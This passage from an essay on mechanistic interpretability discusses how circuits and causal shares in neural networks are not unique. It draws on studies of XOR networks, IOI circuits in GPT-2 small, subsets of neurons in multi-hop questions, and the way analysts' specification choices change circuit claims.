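A range can still omit what each component does in the intact run, which a complete profile would have to include. Like the Shapley value, the range is the same for the original network and the one with the roles reversed. A range is also hard to act on, since someone deciding whether to delete A needs to know which end of 17–67% applies. Lawyers face a similar difficulty when several people cause one injury. In *Causal Comparisons*, an article on dividing legal responsibility, Strassfeld examines what it can mean to say that one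 cause was more important than another.

### When several circuits fit

The invented network's components and connections are all known, so the only question is how to divide the credit. In a real model, researchers must first find the circuit, and several circuits may fit the evidence equally well. This problem can arise even when effects add, so it is separate from interaction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two routes, left and right, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one route carries a 1. The candidate circuits are the left route, the right route, both, and neither. Any route outside the chosen circuit is set to 0.

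| Test | Full network | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, left route set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, right route set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, which are the ordinary faithfulness test, the left route, the right route and the two together all match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the combination. The left and right routes are the same size, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

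Only the circuit with both routes passes the tests in the last two rows. Setting the left route to 1 makes the network output 1, which the right-only circuit fails to predict because it ignores the left route. The left-only circuit fails the opposite test. More generally, adding tests can never increase the number of candidates that pass them all, so if several candidates pass every test, removing tests can't leave only one.

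The right interventions were easy to choose here because the network has only two routes. In a large model, redundant routes may operate on some prompts and not others, and the paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. Knowing that both routes belong to the circuit also doesn't make it any clearer how to split the credit between them, because they feed an OR gate.

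### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many circuits fit, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

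They tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations responded to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

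As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

It is easy to read too much into these counts. The 85 circuits need not be 85 separate mechanisms, because adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes it count as a different circuit. The toy network also has far more capacity than XOR needs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects this should explain why the problem would disappear. They also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique, since it can be useful for prediction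 or control even if others fit equally well.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search method learned which connections to keep, with rewards for doing the task and for keeping few connections. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections. They set the values carried by all connections outside a circuit to zero.

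On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. When the researchers ran the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at the same time, rather than some being backups that respond only after damage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that different circuits can do the task. When they kept only the connections outside the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, even though those connections include all but 96 of the second circuit's. So the second circuit does not keep working normally when the first is removed. Either the 96 shared connections are very important or the rest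 of the model interferes.

One of their smallest circuits gives another reason for doubt. It has just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it picked the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally lowers the right name's logit. But the circuit cuts off the head's queries and keys, so the head should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers John's logit more than Mary's. If this is the explanation, the circuit succeeds by using the head in a way the intact model does not.

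Circuits also differed less when they had to match more of the model's output. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. This fits the two-route proof, in which a more demanding set of questions leaves fewer candidates. But the circuits that matched the whole distribution were also larger, which alone makes some overlap more likely.

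### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of components in a real language model. Yavuz did this in his second study, using questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could answer 10 or 11 of the questions well enough to include.

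For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question about the main character. The models then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent intermediate answer, in 28 of the 32 model-question combinations. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
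|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips it, across questions | 1–6 neurons | 1–8 neurons | 1–7 neurons |
| Of these questions, how many have two separate subsets that each flip it | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Variance explained by adding single-neuron effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |

Flipping the answer never required the full group of neurons. On 17 of the 28 combinations, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. Yet the neurons' effects were nearly additive. The effect of a subset was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects, and few pairs showed a clear interaction.

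These results are compatible because an answer flips when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and each of 12 neurons lowers the score by 1 point. If the score starts just below 4, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three non-overlapping sets of four. If it starts just below 7, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Each neuron's share of the group's effect is one twelfth in both cases, even though many different sets can flip the answer.

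Yavuz found this pattern. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 combinations with a starting score below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher score. He chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is only suggestive.

The ranking of subsets hardly changed when he rephrased a question (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The groups were also fairly specific to their questions. On other questions, the same neurons typically lowered the score by 9–18% of its starting value, compared with 152–189% on their own. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the score considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one. He also chose the neurons mainly for their individual effects, which makes near-additivity more likely. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he did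 not generate text to check whether the separate subsets change what the model writes.

### 15,840 specifications

Miller and colleagues had shown how much the IOI circuit's faithfulness changes when the analyst varies one choice at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together for the same model and task, including the search objective, the replacement value, the score and the sample of prompts. He took every option from published software and registered his analysis plan in advance. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and he wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give the same account.

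After he excluded one search objective that crashed, 15,840 specifications remained, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it was in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. With n_c for the number of specifications that led to claim c, and N for the total, the probability that two random specifications lead to different claims is

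flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate was 73%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of the specifications), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). Using the same score for every circuit lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice did, but only to 59%.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the flip rate to 27%, while random circuits of matching sizes had a rate of 42%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but size affects this too. About 18% of the pairs consist of a 10-connection circuit and a 10,000-connection one, and these cannot overlap by more than 0.1%. Still, circuits of the same size often led to different claims, and the prompts one circuit got right were almost no help in predicting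 which ones another got right.

Mahale's study is also a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. A replication on a second model was planned but not yet run. The 73% concerns claims about a circuit's location and size, so it isn't an error rate for causal shares. But a causal share is always defined for a particular circuit, so two analysts who start from different circuits have no reason to expect the same share.

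### A reproducible answer to the wrong question

A common standard would remove most of this disagreement and make results easier to compare. Researchers who used the same prompts, score, replacement values and search method would get nearly the same circuit and the same share. But their agreement would not show that the alternatives the standard excludes are wrong. Mahale's flip rate, for example, would fall to 0% under any complete standard, whether that standard led to the early layers or the late ones.

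A standard can also specify the wrong measurement. Suppose it requires zero ablation with the rest of the network free to respond. Every laboratory would then report a share of 17% for A, including those that wanted to know what produced the output and needed the direct share of 67%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this mismatch between measurement and claim from random error and non-uniqueness. For example, overwriting a component has a definite effect, but a large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there. The paper also concedes that researchers could choose a specification that favors their preferred explanation, and recommends only that they disclose the choice.

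Every measurement depends on the question it is meant to answer, and a clear purpose often settles much of the specification. To predict the effect of deleting A, an experimenter should replace A's output with zero and let B respond. A vaguer purpose, such as finding out how much the score depends on the information A carries, leaves more choices open. The experimenter could reasonably use mean ablation or resampling, with the signal present in half or 90% of the reference prompts. In the earlier tests, A's share ranged from 2% to 17% of the full score, depending on these choices. If the purpose gives no reason to prefer one of them, that range is part of the result, and reporting only one figure makes the result look more certain than it is.
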